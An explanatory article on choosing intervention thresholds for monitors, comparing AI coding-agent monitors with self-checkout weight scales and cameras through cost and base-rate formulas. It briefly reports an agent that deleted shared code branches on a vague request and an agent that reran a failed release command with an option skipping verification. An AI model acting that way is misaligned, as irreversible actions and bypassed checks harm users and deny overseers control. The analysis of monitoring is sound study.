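# Choosing intervention thresholds for AI agent monitors when false alarms carry real costs

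## What a monitor's threshold decides

A monitor is a system that watches actions and judges whether each one looks wrong. Shops use monitors at self-checkout machines, and companies that build or use AI agents use them to check what the agents do. Every monitor needs an intervention threshold, the level of suspicion at which it does more than record the action, such as showing a prompt, calling a member of staff or blocking the action. Whoever sets the threshold has to weigh the harm the monitor lets through against the trouble it causes people who have done nothing wrong.

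An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or using websites. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code, stored on the user's own machine or on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic built its monitor to block commands like this one because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

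At self-checkout, shoppers scan and pay for their items without a cashier. In stores that have the machines, 54% of transactions now go through them, according to an industry study of 39 retailers summarised in Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026). Many machines weigh whatever the shopper puts in the bagging area and raise an alert if the total differs from the expected weight of the scanned items. The shopper may have bagged a jar of coffee without scanning it, or the shop's records may hold the wrong weight for another item in the bag. Wrong records are common enough that *Self Checkout*, from ECR Retail Loss, an industry group of retailers and academics, names out-of-date weight databases as a particular source of false interventions.

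Both monitors face the same four outcomes.

| | The action is harmful | The action is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor intervenes** | Correct stop: the user wanted the shared branches kept; the shopper never scanned the coffee | False alarm: the user did mean the shared branches; the shopper paid for everything and a stored weight is wrong |
| **The monitor lets it through** | Miss: colleagues lose their work; the shop loses the coffee | Correct pass: the old branches go, as the user wished; the shopper pays and leaves |

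The monitor can't directly observe which column an action belongs in. That depends on what the user meant, which the monitor can't see, just as the shop can't see what a shopper has already put in the bag. "Harmful" here describes the result, whatever the motive. A shopper who forgets to scan an item costs the shop as much as one who cheats, and the agent that deleted the branches did harm even though it was trying to help.

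### Why the two errors trade off

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) explain in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* why changing the threshold moves these rates in opposite directions. They treat the evidence in each case as a point on a scale, such as the eye pressure that doctors measure to look for glaucoma. In their illustration, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 on an invented scale and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. Because readings between 10 and 40 could come from either group, no cutoff eliminates both errors. A doctor who treats every reading of 30 or more as glaucoma will miss the diseased eyes below 30 and alarm some healthy patients. Lowering the cutoff to 20 reduces the misses but alarms more healthy patients.

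In their mammography example, radiologists who act whenever the probability of cancer reaches 5% find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they find 95 cancers but wrongly flag 50 healthy women.

Unlike a change of threshold, a better monitor can reduce both misses and false alarms, because its evidence separates harmful actions from harmless ones more clearly. Swets and colleagues report a study in which general radiologists read mammograms in their usual way, then read them again months later with a checklist of features and a statistical formula that turned their ratings into a probability of cancer. With the false-alarm rate held at 20%, the share of cancers found rose from 67% to 80%. The radiologists could instead have kept finding 67% and cut false alarms from 20% to 8%. On the difficult cases in a later study, the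 improvement was large enough to raise detection by about 8 percentage points and lower false alarms by about 8 points at the same time.

So a buyer can learn very little from one error rate alone. Two HIV blood tests in the same review had equal underlying accuracy. One caught 95% of infections and flagged 17% of uninfected people, while the other caught 92% and flagged 5%. The rates differed because the manufacturers had set different thresholds, and Swets and colleagues found no published reasons for either choice.

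### Rare harms and low precision

Two more quantities matter as soon as harm is rare. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful before any check. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are in fact harmful. If π is the base rate, d the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

When π is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is also very small. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through an example for software that detects break-ins on a computer network. It assumes a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about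 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Swets and colleagues give a more extreme case, a luggage scanner that detects 95% of plastic explosives and wrongly flags 5% of harmless bags. Because so few bags contain explosives, the estimate was five million false alarms for each real detection.

"False-alarm rate" can mean either the share of harmless actions that are flagged or the share of alarms that are false. Axelsson uses it both ways in the same article. A monitor that flags one harmless action in a thousand can still be wrong in 98 of every 100 alarms, so it is worth checking which figure a vendor is quoting.

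### The cost rule

Low precision looks like failure, but whether it is depends on what the outcomes are worth. Let p be the probability that a particular action is harmful, given everything the monitor has observed. Let B be the net benefit of intervening on a harmful action: the loss averted, less whatever the intervention itself costs. Let C be the net cost of intervening on a harmless one, which is mostly friction, the delay, effort and annoyance that a check imposes on honest users. If the monitor intervenes, it gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Intervening therefore pays when

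pB > (1 − p)C,

which rearranges to

p > C/(C + B).

If a false alarm does as much harm as a correct stop does good, the threshold is 50%. If the correct stop does nine times as much good, the threshold is 10%. Medicine has used the same rule since the 1970s to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) restate it in *The threshold model revisited* as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating somebody who is not ill. This is the same as the monitor's formula, with H in place of C.

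B and C are both differences between intervening and letting the same action go ahead, and they are easy to get wrong. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns against measuring different entries in a cost table from different baselines. For example, a shop that records a theft as a gain when it is prevented and as a loss when it is missed counts the value of the goods twice.

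Elkan also points out that the best action can be the one that suits the less likely case. A bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In his example, refusing a good customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance plus the 2% fee it would have earned, while refusing a fraudster saves the full amount and prevents a further $20 in later fraud. For a $100 payment, C is $22 and B is $120, so the bank should refuse once the probability of fraud passes about 15%. For a $1,000 payment, the threshold drops to about 4%. This is also a reason not to use a single threshold for everything an agent does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a severity scale that runs from 0, for overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for leaking a company's entire source code. Blocking the leak is worth far more than saving the scratch file, but the interruption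 may bother the user about as much in both cases.

Many monitors produce a score that measures the strength of the evidence and leaves the base rate out. For these it helps to restate the rule using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the action were harmful than if it were harmless. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of harm after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The cost rule requires those final odds to exceed C/B. So the monitor should intervene when

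likelihood ratio > (C/B) × (1 − π)/π.

Swets and colleagues give this formula in slightly different notation and trace it to 1954 work on detecting electronic signals. Unlike the first version, it shows that the required evidence changes with the base rate, even though the required probability stays the same. In HIV testing, for example, estimated infections per 100,000 people ranged from 30 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. With costs held constant and equal, the likelihood ratio needed for a positive result falls from about 3,000 for the donors to about 1 for the clinic visitors, but the tests used the same cutoff for every group.

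The rule also needs a well-calibrated value of p, and a language model's stated confidence is a poor fit. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four small open-weight models report their confidence after each step of a mathematics problem. At the step where the reasoning first went wrong, average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the model. A monitor that used those figures without correcting them would rarely intervene.

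Theron also measured something close to B and C. Compared with a high-confidence tag, a low-confidence tag inserted at the faulty step raised the correction rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. The same tag inserted at a sound step led models to discard good reasoning and cut the share of problems solved by as much as 22.8 points. When the gain and the damage are similar in size, the threshold is near 50%, and a monitor that intervenes too readily does real harm.

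### A worked example

If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, a false alarm loses 1 unit and a correct stop gains 100, the monitor should interrupt an action when the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%. Given the base rate, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio above (1/100) × 999, or about 10, to reach that threshold. Interrupting is therefore worthwhile once the evidence is about ten times as likely to come from a harmful action as from an innocent one, even though the action is still about 99% likely to be innocent.

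In this example, the operator's monitor has three possible settings and a million actions to check, 1,000 of which are harmful. The detection figures are invented, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Setting | Harmful actions caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 600 | 0.1% | 999 | 38% | 59,001 |
| Middle threshold | 800 | 1% | 9,990 | 7% | 70,010 |
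| Low threshold | 850 | 3% | 29,970 | 3% | 55,030 |

The middle threshold is the best of the three, even though 93% of its interventions are false alarms. An operator who chose by precision would pick the high threshold and lose 11,009 units of benefit. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 200 more harmful actions, worth 20,000 units, and adds 8,991 false alarms. The extra actions flagged have a likelihood ratio of about 22, above the required 10. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches only 50 more harmful actions, worth 5,000 units, and adds 19,980 false alarms. The likelihood ratio for that step is 2.5, below the required 10.

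The same quantities determine whether a monitor is worth having at all. It beats doing nothing as long as its false-alarm rate stays below π/(1 − π) × d × B/C. That ceiling is a comfortable 8% for the middle setting, but it is much lower when a correct stop gains little. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that halt a simulated robot when its task seems to be failing. Halting a doomed attempt saves some time, while halting a good one requires a reset and a fresh attempt. Failures were common, occurring in 66 of 481 runs in one of the main test sets. Yet under the paper's cost assumptions, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately would beat never intervening only if its false-alarm rate stayed below a limit of 2.0% to 3.3%. The real monitors passed in 61 of 75 verdicts on the usual measures of detection and timing, but when judged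 by the cost of acting on their alarms, they beat never intervening in none of 15.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each action as a separate decision. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) distinguishes this from deciding how to use a fixed number of flags. A team that can read only fifty alerts a day faces the second kind of decision.

The threshold calculation also takes the base rate, the quality of the evidence and the two costs as given, even though people and agents respond to the check itself. ECR Retail Loss lists ways shoppers avoid scanning an item at self-checkout, such as putting it straight into a bag next to the bagging area, where the scale cannot weigh it. Anthropic describes an agent whose command to release new software failed a preliminary check. The agent then ran the command again with an option that skipped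 verification. The people who receive the alarms also change how they respond. Swets and colleagues describe aviation officials asking whether one true warning in twenty is enough to keep pilots responding quickly. The US Federal Aviation Administration at one point ordered airlines to shut down their collision-warning devices because the alarms were badly distracting pilots and controllers. The least realistic number in the worked example is probably the cost of 1 unit per false alarm, which stays the same from the first false alarm to the ten-thousandth.

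Some harms are so large or so uncertain that nobody can put a credible figure on B, and as B grows without limit, the threshold falls towards zero and the monitor stops everything. Officials dislike naming a figure even for more ordinary harms. Swets and colleagues observe that no court has ever said how many safe people a hospital should detain to avoid releasing one who turns out to be violent. They reply that any threshold implies such a figure. Running the cost rule backwards recovers it. A radiologist who acts at a 5% probability of cancer is treating the benefit of a correct alarm as 19 times the harm of a false one, and one who acts at 2% is treating it as 49 times. These judgements can differ widely when they are left unstated. In a survey of medical directors at AIDS testing centres, a quarter would discuss reduced life expectancy with a patient once the probability of infection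 passed 15%, while half wanted at least 95%.

An operator who cannot settle on B can cap the false-alarm rate and catch as much as possible within that cap. *Learn then Bet* (2026) builds such a cap into the training of a monitor for AI agents. On a set of software-repair tasks, the monitor reduced the number of tokens a coding agent read and wrote by 34%, with a false-alarm rate of about 14%. Someone still has to choose the cap, and for any given monitor that choice implies a ratio of B to C, just as choosing a threshold does.

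## The scale in the bagging area

Edwards (2012), in *Dynamic Security For A Self-checkout Terminal*, a patent application from the checkout manufacturer NCR, describes the weight check at self-checkout. When a shopper scans a five-pound bag of sugar, the software looks up its expected weight. The shopper then puts the sugar on the scale, and the software subtracts the previous total from the new one to find the bag's weight. If that weight is close enough to the expected one, the machine accepts the item. Edwards suggests a tolerance of 5% for sugar, which leaks a little on its way to the shelf, so anything from 4.75 to 5.25 pounds passes. Canned corn varies less and gets a narrower range. When a weight falls outside the range, the machine notifies the self-checkout attendant and stops until the attendant has dealt with the problem and told it to continue.

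Some machines let the shopper try to fix a mismatch before an attendant steps in. Mason's *System and method for updating a database of weights* describes an NCR terminal that asks the shopper to take the item off the scale and scan it again. If the weights still don't match, an attendant can approve the sale.

The tolerance is the intervention threshold. In *Personalization of self-checkout security*, Edwards (2008) sets it using the standard deviation of past weighings, which measures how much individual packs vary from the average. In his example, a pound of butter weighs 1.08 pounds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The last column below adds the effect of each setting on an honest shopper with 20 items, assuming every product varies in weight like the butter and the items' errors are independent.

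| Tolerance | Accepted weight of butter | Genuine packs accepted | Honest 20-item baskets with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1.05 to 1.11 lb | 67% | almost all |
| 2 standard deviations | 1.02 to 1.14 lb | 95% | 64% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.99 to 1.17 lb | 99% | 18% |

A small error rate per item becomes a large one per basket. The 18% figure is sensitive to rounding. A true bell curve puts 99.7% of packs within three standard deviations, which would lower the figure to about 5%. Edwards proposes giving the widest band to customers with a good record and the narrowest to first-time users. On his own numbers, a first-time user would then fail the check on about one honestly scanned item in three.

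A wide band has a drawback too, since it can let unscanned items through. With a 5% tolerance on five pounds of sugar, a shopper could put down the sugar together with an unscanned item weighing up to a quarter of a pound, and the total could still pass. Some losses can't be prevented at any setting. If a shopper weighs grapes and selects carrots on the screen, the weight in the bag will match the weight on the bill. A scale also can't distinguish between two products that weigh the same but sell for very different prices, or stop somebody who scans everything correctly and leaves without paying.

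### Where false alerts come from

Out-of-date weight records, the cause that ECR Retail Loss singles out, result partly from how the database is updated. In Edwards's 2008 design, the software updates a product's average with each weight it accepts. A pack that has changed size falls outside the band, so its weight never enters the average. Mason gives the example of a detergent maker that adds eight ounces to the box for a promotion. Every box then fails until the database is updated. To make that update, the terminal keeps a provisional weight for the product and counts how many confirmed weighings fall close to it. The software adopts the new weight once the count is high enough.

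The first honest buyers of the bigger box therefore correct the stored weight, and each sets off a false alert. Mason's invention speeds this up by counting each weighing by an attendant as two or three by customers. It can also record which employee did the weighing, since a dishonest employee could otherwise get a false weight accepted.

Other false alerts start on the scale itself. Children lean on it or put things on it, and Edwards's 2012 application suggests different settings for school holidays partly for that reason. Mason mentions a downdraught from the store's ventilation as another cause. An empty bag also adds weight that no scanned item explains. In *Self-Checkout Alert Reduction Based on Packaging Detection*, the machine detects which type of store-supplied bag the shopper has taken and allows for its weight. A shopper's own bag is harder to allow for because it could weigh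 almost anything.

A dirty scale is worse than a broken one, because staff notice a broken one. Edwards (2009), in *Weight scale fault detection*, describes objects that lodge between the scale's top plate and the cabinet and make the scale read low. Alerts increase gradually, and honest, experienced customers get stopped for no reason they can see. His remedy is to express each item's error in standard deviations,

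error = (measured weight − average weight) / standard deviation,

and add up the errors over a whole transaction. On a sound scale, the positive and negative errors tend to cancel. On a scale that drags, they pile up in one direction. The software also averages the size of the errors, ignoring their sign, to catch a scale that has become erratic without leaning either way. Repairing the scale, or correcting the detergent's weight, improves the monitor itself, so false alarms fall without any more unpaid goods getting through.

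### What the scales save

The most detailed loss figures come from *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018), which Adrian Beck of the University of Leicester wrote for the ECR Retail Loss Group, an industry group. Thirteen retailers took part, including Tesco, Walmart and Kroger, with a combined turnover of €586 billion. Beck interviewed 73 people at these companies and two technology suppliers, and collected whatever loss data the retailers could provide. Several other retailers agreed to take part but withdrew when they found they had no useful data on losses at their self-checkouts.

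Beck measured losses as shrink, the stock a shop loses to theft, error or damage, usually given as a percentage of sales. He estimates that each 1% of sales passing through fixed self-checkout machines adds at least 1 basis point (0.01% of sales) to a store's shrink. A store that takes half its sales this way would therefore lose at least an extra 0.5% of sales. An extra 0.5% is a 75% increase on the 0.67% that Beck uses as the grocery average, but only about a 33% increase on the figure of around 1.5% in a later report from the group.

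The estimate combines measurement and judgement. Two companies supplied video evidence covering €72 billion of self-checkout sales. Unscanned goods came to 0.44% of those sales, or 0.44 basis points for each 1% of sales through the machines. Beck raised the figure to 1 basis point to allow for losses the video did not capture, such as misidentified produce and customers who left without paying. He drew on the other data, his interviews and his own experience to make this adjustment. Both companies had switched off their scales, mainly to reduce alerts, so the measured part of the estimate covers machines without the weight check.

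Data from a separate set of about 2,000 stores give the figure some support. Stores that put 55% to 60% of transactions through the machines had shrink 21 basis points higher than stores in the low thirties, or a little under 1 basis point per percentage point. Beck could not adjust for other differences between the stores.

One grocer could separate its stores by whether the machines weighed the shopping.

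| Type of store | Number of stores | Shrink, relative to stores with no self-checkout |
|---|---|---|
| No self-checkout | over 1,800 | – |
| Self-checkout with scales | 740 | 52% higher |
| Self-checkout without scales | 32 | 147% higher |

The 147% compares self-checkout without scales to no self-checkout, so it is not the effect of removing the scales. Stores whose machines had no scales lost a little over 60% more than stores whose machines had them. On the most generous reading, the scales prevented about two-thirds of the extra loss that came with self-checkout.

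That reading holds only if the three groups of stores were otherwise alike, which ECR Retail Loss Group could not establish. The published figures don't show why 32 stores had machines without scales, or how much of their trade went through those machines. The stores may have differed in location, size or staffing. Shrink also covers the whole shop, including the stockroom and the staffed tills, so a difference in shrink may not have come from the machines.

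The study's video evidence gives another reason to doubt the store comparison. If missing scales explained the whole gap between the second and third rows, they would account for 38% of all shrink in the 32 stores. At the two companies that had switched their scales off, all the non-scanning caught on video came to 9.5% of shrink. The video missed some losses that a scale might catch, such as a cheap item scanned in place of an expensive one, and the 32 stores may have relied more heavily on self-checkout, but these factors seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. The scales probably reduce losses, but the store comparison is a poor guide to how much.

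For ECR Retail Loss Group's *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (2022), Beck surveyed 93 retailers in 25 countries, which together accounted for about 13% of global retail sales. Among them, 71% of the grocers and 30% of the other retailers used weight checks. Both groups rated these checks the most effective control on fixed machines, ahead of better selection and training of attendants and of cameras that detect unscanned items. The ranking doesn't favor Everseen, which sells such cameras and helped pay for the study.

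This ranking is based on opinions, though. Beck notes that many respondents declined to choose, and that those who did choose did not necessarily base their choice on any evaluation. Most respondents worked in loss prevention, where people are accountable for stolen stock and have less reason to count annoyed customers. Their answers are therefore better evidence about B, the benefit of a correct stop, than about C, the cost of a false alarm.

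### Looser checks at busy times

The companies in the 2018 study used the same technology very differently. Some kept the full check, which one interviewee called "our safety net". Others considered switching the scales off but didn't, including one retailer that described the weight system as "a real battle" because of the frustration it caused. A third group tried loosening, which means raising the threshold, adding exceptions or switching a check off because of its friction.

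One form of loosening was to switch the scales off at peak hours. The cost rule gives this some support. A false alarm delays one person when the store is quiet, but when there is a queue it also takes a machine out of use and delays everyone waiting. C is therefore higher at busy times, and the monitor should require stronger evidence before it stops anyone. Edwards's 2012 application automates the adjustment with a timetable of settings based on the store's past traffic, with overrides for holidays. The software can tighten the check if the day is quieter than expected. One setting multiplies every product's tolerance, so a value of 2 would let the sugar's weight vary by 10%. Edwards acknowledges that looser settings raise the risk of shrink and would confine them to busy periods.

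NCR also owns a patent that recommends the opposite. *System and method for performing a security check at a checkout terminal* (Edwards, 2013) deals with loose goods that shoppers weigh and identify themselves. Its software narrows the accepted range when the store is busy or the attendant is occupied, because a dishonest shopper may expect less supervision. Under the cost rule, the 2012 design responds to a rise in C and the 2013 design to a rise in the base rate. If a busy hour doubled both the cost of a false alarm and the odds that an item was unpaid for, the two changes would cancel and the evidence threshold should stay the same. Neither document gives data on how theft varies with queue length, so a retailer would have to measure that before choosing between them.

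Shoppers may also learn when the check is loose. To make that harder, Edwards's 2012 application varies the settings at random, for example by leaving 30% of items unchecked in busy periods and 10% in quieter ones. It also suggests stricter checks on cheap items than on expensive ones, because the fraud involves scanning something cheap and bagging something expensive.

### Ignoring the first mismatch

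One retailer told ECR Retail Loss Group that it had kept its scales on but, to improve service, had set its machines to ignore the first mismatch in each transaction and act on any later ones. Eighteen months after the change, it reported no "big increase in shrink" and said its customers were "a lot happier". Edwards's 2012 application includes the same option, called "exception forgiveness", which is normally set to zero.

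Some assumed numbers show why customers would notice. Suppose a basket holds n items and each correctly scanned item has an independent chance q of failing the weight check. With the full check, the chance that an honest shopper gets an alert is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If the machine ignores the first mismatch, an alert requires at least two, and the chance falls to

1 − (1 − q)^n − nq(1 − q)^(n−1).

For 20 items and a 1% chance of a false mismatch on each, the first formula gives 18.2% and the second gives 1.7%. The table extends the calculation to shoppers who leave one or two of their 20 items unscanned, assuming that an unscanned item always produces a mismatch.

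| Rule | Alert for an honest shopper | Alert with one item unscanned | Alert with two items unscanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every mismatch | 18.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Ignore the first | 1.7% | 17.4% | 100% |
| Ignore the first two | 0.1% | 1.5% | 16.5% |

Ignoring the first mismatch removes nine in ten of the honest shoppers' alerts, but it also lets 83% of the people who skip a single item leave without an alert. The other 17.4% trigger an alert, though not always for the unscanned item. If that item is the first mismatch, the machine ignores it and later raises the alert over something the shopper did pay for. The alert falls on the unscanned item in only about 9% of visits where someone skips one item. Under these assumptions, the rule still raises an alert whenever someone skips two items, so the usual loss is one item per visit, though a shopper who knows the rule will choose an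 expensive one.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how strong a piece of evidence a single mismatch is. An honest basket produces exactly one with probability nq(1 − q)^(n−1). A basket with one unscanned item produces exactly one with probability (1 − q)^(n−1), since the other items must all pass. Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio:

1/(nq).

The likelihood ratio for a mismatch here is 5. If one basket in 50 contains a single unscanned item, the prior odds against an unscanned item are 49 to 1, and acting on a lone mismatch is worthwhile only when B is at least about ten times C. For a €3 item, a false alarm would have to cost the shop less than about 30 cents, including the attendant's time and the customer's irritation. Many shops would put the cost higher, and for them ignoring the first mismatch is the right choice.

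By the same formula, cutting false mismatches from 1% of items to 0.1% would raise the likelihood ratio to 50. The full check would then stop only 2% of honest 20-item baskets, nearly as few as the forgiving rule stops now, and it would still catch every single unscanned item. If the shop can manage this improvement, it is a better option than changing the threshold, so it makes sense to spend money on the weight database first.

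The share of honest shoppers interrupted also depends on basket size. With five items and the original 1% false alarm rate per item, the full check interrupts 5% of them, which may be tolerable. With 50 items it interrupts 39%, and even the forgiving rule interrupts 9%. A fixed allowance per transaction doesn't suit either basket size especially well.

The weakest assumption behind the 1.7% figure is that false mismatches are independent. Somebody who buys four of the promotional detergent boxes gets four mismatches, and the machine ignores only one. A dragging scale can cause false mismatches for half the basket. When false mismatches cluster like this, the forgiving rule helps honest shoppers less than the figure suggests.

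Several things could explain why the retailer saw no big rise in shrink after weakening the check on single items so much. Customers may not have known about the change, or few of them may have been skipping items. The full check may also have been catching less than the table assumes, if attendants often cleared alerts without looking in the bag. But the retailer gave no figures, and a modest increase could easily have gone unnoticed, because shops usually measure shrink by counting stock, often once a year, which doesn't show how each item went missing.

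Some of what the rule lets through is also honest error. In ECR Retail Loss Group's 2022 survey, retailers attributed an average of 43% of losses at fixed machines to malicious behaviour, which leaves more than half to errors involving shoppers, products or systems. Most people who forgot to scan an item would presumably pay for it after an alert.

### Switching the scales off

Three of the 13 companies in the 2018 study had turned the weight check off, mainly to spare shoppers the frustration of alerts. One interviewee expected losses to rise but thought the change was worthwhile, and said that having to turn the scales back on to control losses would be "a failure point". ECR Retail Loss Group considered turning the check off risky because shops had few other controls at the time. It recommended adapting the check to its setting instead.

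An interviewee at another company raised a different objection. Once a store has turned the scales off, "it is very hard to go back without generating very negative customer feedback". Shoppers get used to a checkout that doesn't stop them, so the old alerts feel like a new nuisance when they return. The cost rule has no term for this. A retailer that loosens too far may be unable to return to the stricter setting, and may discover the extra losses only at the next stock count. People who supervise coding agents also loosen their checks when they are interrupted repeatedly.

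A limited trial is more useful because the decision is hard to reverse. A retailer can switch off the alerts in a few dozen randomly chosen stores and count stock there more often than usual. It can also leave the scales running and record mismatches without acting on them, so that shoppers aren't interrupted but the retailer still learns how often the full check would have intervened. If the grocer had chosen its 32 stores without scales at random, the gap between 52% and 147% would be a far better measure of the scales' value.

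## Cameras and on-screen prompts at self-checkout

A camera above a self-checkout machine can catch an unscanned item that goes into a bag on the floor, where the scale can't weigh it. ECR Retail Loss describes software that follows each product as it moves across and around the scanner and compares the movement with the till's record of scanned items. If a carton of milk crosses the scan area without a recorded scan, the software raises an alert. It doesn't need a weight database, so a bigger box of detergent doesn't cause a false alarm.

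Early versions produced many false alarms and many misses. Suppliers say newer ones are much more accurate, but tracking movement is no better than a scale at catching a shopper who weighs grapes as onions. The software has to recognise products to catch that. Checking only the shopper's claim, and raising an alert if the item on the scale doesn't look like onions, is easier than picking the right product out of as many as 50,000 while the shopper waits. In 2018 none of the retailers that ECR Retail Loss Group studied had rolled out product recognition, and one said it "would be utopia". In ECR's 2022 survey, 41% of grocers were trialling or planning product recognition, and 53% were trialling or planning missed-scan detection.

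Some shops use a camera to check the scale's alerts. In the earlier 20-item basket example, a weight mismatch alone raises the probability of an unscanned item from 2% to about 9%. Suppose the camera flags a missed scan in 80% of the baskets that contain one and in 8% of those that don't. If the camera also flags this basket, the probability rises to about 50%. If it doesn't, the probability drops to about 2%, and the attendant doesn't need to step in. This assumes that the two checks go wrong for different reasons. A shopper who rearranges the bagging area might cause both to err.

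### A prompt before a visit

Cameras also make it easier to use a graded response, a set of increasingly burdensome interventions, each with its own threshold. Chain Store Age's *Kroger rolls out visual AI-based self-checkout* describes one at 1,700 stores of the American grocer Kroger, which built its system with the Irish company Everseen. When the software detects a missed scan, the screen shows the error and prompts the shopper to fix it. If the shopper can't, the system alerts an employee's mobile device, and the employee comes over to rescan the item. Kroger says shoppers resolve more than 75% of scanning errors without help.

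Tesco introduced a more pointed prompt in some British stores in 2025. According to the BBC's *Tesco shoppers mock 'VAR'-style cameras at self-checkout*, the screen replays a video of the failed scan with the message "The last item wasn't scanned properly. Remove from bagging area and try again." Many people joked about football referees, but one shopper said the system punished honest customers and another vowed to stop using self-checkout. A Tesco worker who often watched ten machines alone was grateful for it. These few comments don't show how many customers mind, but they suggest that a prompt can upset some of them even when no employee gets involved.

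### The dispute at Walmart

Walmart began installing Everseen's system in 2017 and had it in more than 2,000 stores by early 2020, according to HuffPost's *Self-Checkout Headaches May Be Putting Walmart Workers Too Close To Shoppers* (2020). As the cameras went in, the company removed many of its weight sensors. A spokeswoman said that shrink had fallen at the stores with cameras, Engadget (2019) reported. Walmart gave no specifics, according to RetailWire's *Walmart using cameras and AI to thwart theft at the checkout* (2019), so it is unclear how large the fall was or whether stores without them saw one too.

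The complaints became public during the coronavirus pandemic. HuffPost reviewed emails in which corporate employees discussed how the system flagged properly scanned items and sent workers to customers who had done nothing wrong. The employees wondered whether to shut it down so that workers could keep their distance, even though stores would lose a safeguard against theft. One employee told HuffPost that the problem was "no longer just an annoyance" but had become "a health issue."

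Employees also complained about misses. Staff at Walmart's head office sent *Wired* a video in which the system raised no alert when someone scanned two of the same item at once, according to Fox Business' *Walmart says employee complaints about AI technology are a non-issue*. Their mock thefts totaled $100.

Walmart told HuffPost that the data it had evaluated didn't show a problem, and that attendants also had to approach customers about coupons and payment cards. A spokesman told Fox Business that the company had recently improved the system and considered it the best option for customers. Everseen declined to say whether it knew how often its system made mistakes.

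Neither company published a false-alarm rate or a miss rate, so an outsider can't settle the argument. The video proves that one kind of miss was possible, but not that shoppers often got away with it. Attendants' complaints are biased toward false alarms, because attendants handle those and rarely learn about the misses. If both errors were common, no change of threshold would have satisfied the employees, and Walmart would have needed better detection.

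The employees had a good reason to reopen the question in 2020. A visit to a shopper used to take a minute, but now it also carried a risk of infection. If that made each false alarm three times as harmful, the highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor was still worth running would have fallen to a third of its earlier level. A system that was worth running in 2019 could then have done more harm than good, even if it made no more mistakes than before. Walmart could also have relied more on prompts, since shoppers who correct their own errors don't need an employee to come close.

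### Losses at 39 retailers

More recent figures come from the *Self-Checkout Loss Report 2026*, which ECR Retail Loss commissioned from Matt Hopkins, a criminologist at the University of Leicester. The 39 participating retailers have a combined turnover of €1 trillion. Neerman (2026) reports in *Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage* that in their stores with self-checkout, the machines handle 54% of transactions but only 41% of sales. The average self-checkout basket is therefore worth about 60% of the average basket at a staffed till.

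Shrink rose by an average of 22% in the first year after stores introduced self-checkout. Stores with the machines also lost 33% more than comparable stores without them, although Retail Customer Experience notes that the effect varied widely with the retailer, the type of store and its customers. The Grocer described the 22% as a rise in theft, but the university's account refers to store losses, which include honest mistakes. Nobody knows how much of the loss is theft. Retailers' own estimates of its share of self-checkout losses ranged from 6% to 80%. The 43% average from ECR's 2022 survey isn't much more reliable, since only 32% of respondents had done any research on the question. Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss says that everyday mistakes by ordinary people cause most of the loss. He may be right, but the estimates vary too much to confirm it.

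The study separates losses by type. The last column multiplies frequency by cost.

| Type of loss | Share of transactions | Average cost | Cost per 1,000 transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed scan | 1% to 4.8% | €2.50 | €25 to €120 |
| Wrong product selected | 0.18% to 0.2% | €1.50 | about €3 |
| Walkaway | much rarer | €88 | depends on frequency |

In a walkaway, the shopper leaves without paying for anything. Some do it deliberately, while others don't notice that a contactless payment has failed. If one in every 3,500 transactions were a walkaway, a shop would lose as much as it does at the low end of the range for missed scans. In ECR Retail Loss's *Tackling the Self-Checkout “Walkaway” Problem*, a 2025 survey of 18 retailers, some put walkaways at 20% to 30% of their self-checkout losses.

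Convenience Store reports that total losses are no higher than in 2018 and takes this as a sign that the industry is managing self-checkout better. The Grocer reports that self-checkout losses have risen as a share of store sales over the same period. Both can be true if other losses, such as damaged stock or theft from the shelves, have fallen. In that case, the total would be poor evidence that self-checkout is better managed. Comparing losses per self-checkout transaction in 2018 and 2026 would be a fairer test.

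### When a visit pays for itself

These costs make it possible to work out how many false alarms a shop should tolerate. Suppose an attendant costs €15 an hour, so that a one-minute visit costs €0.25. If the visit always recovers the loss when there is one, it pays for itself when

probability of a real loss > cost of the visit / size of the loss.

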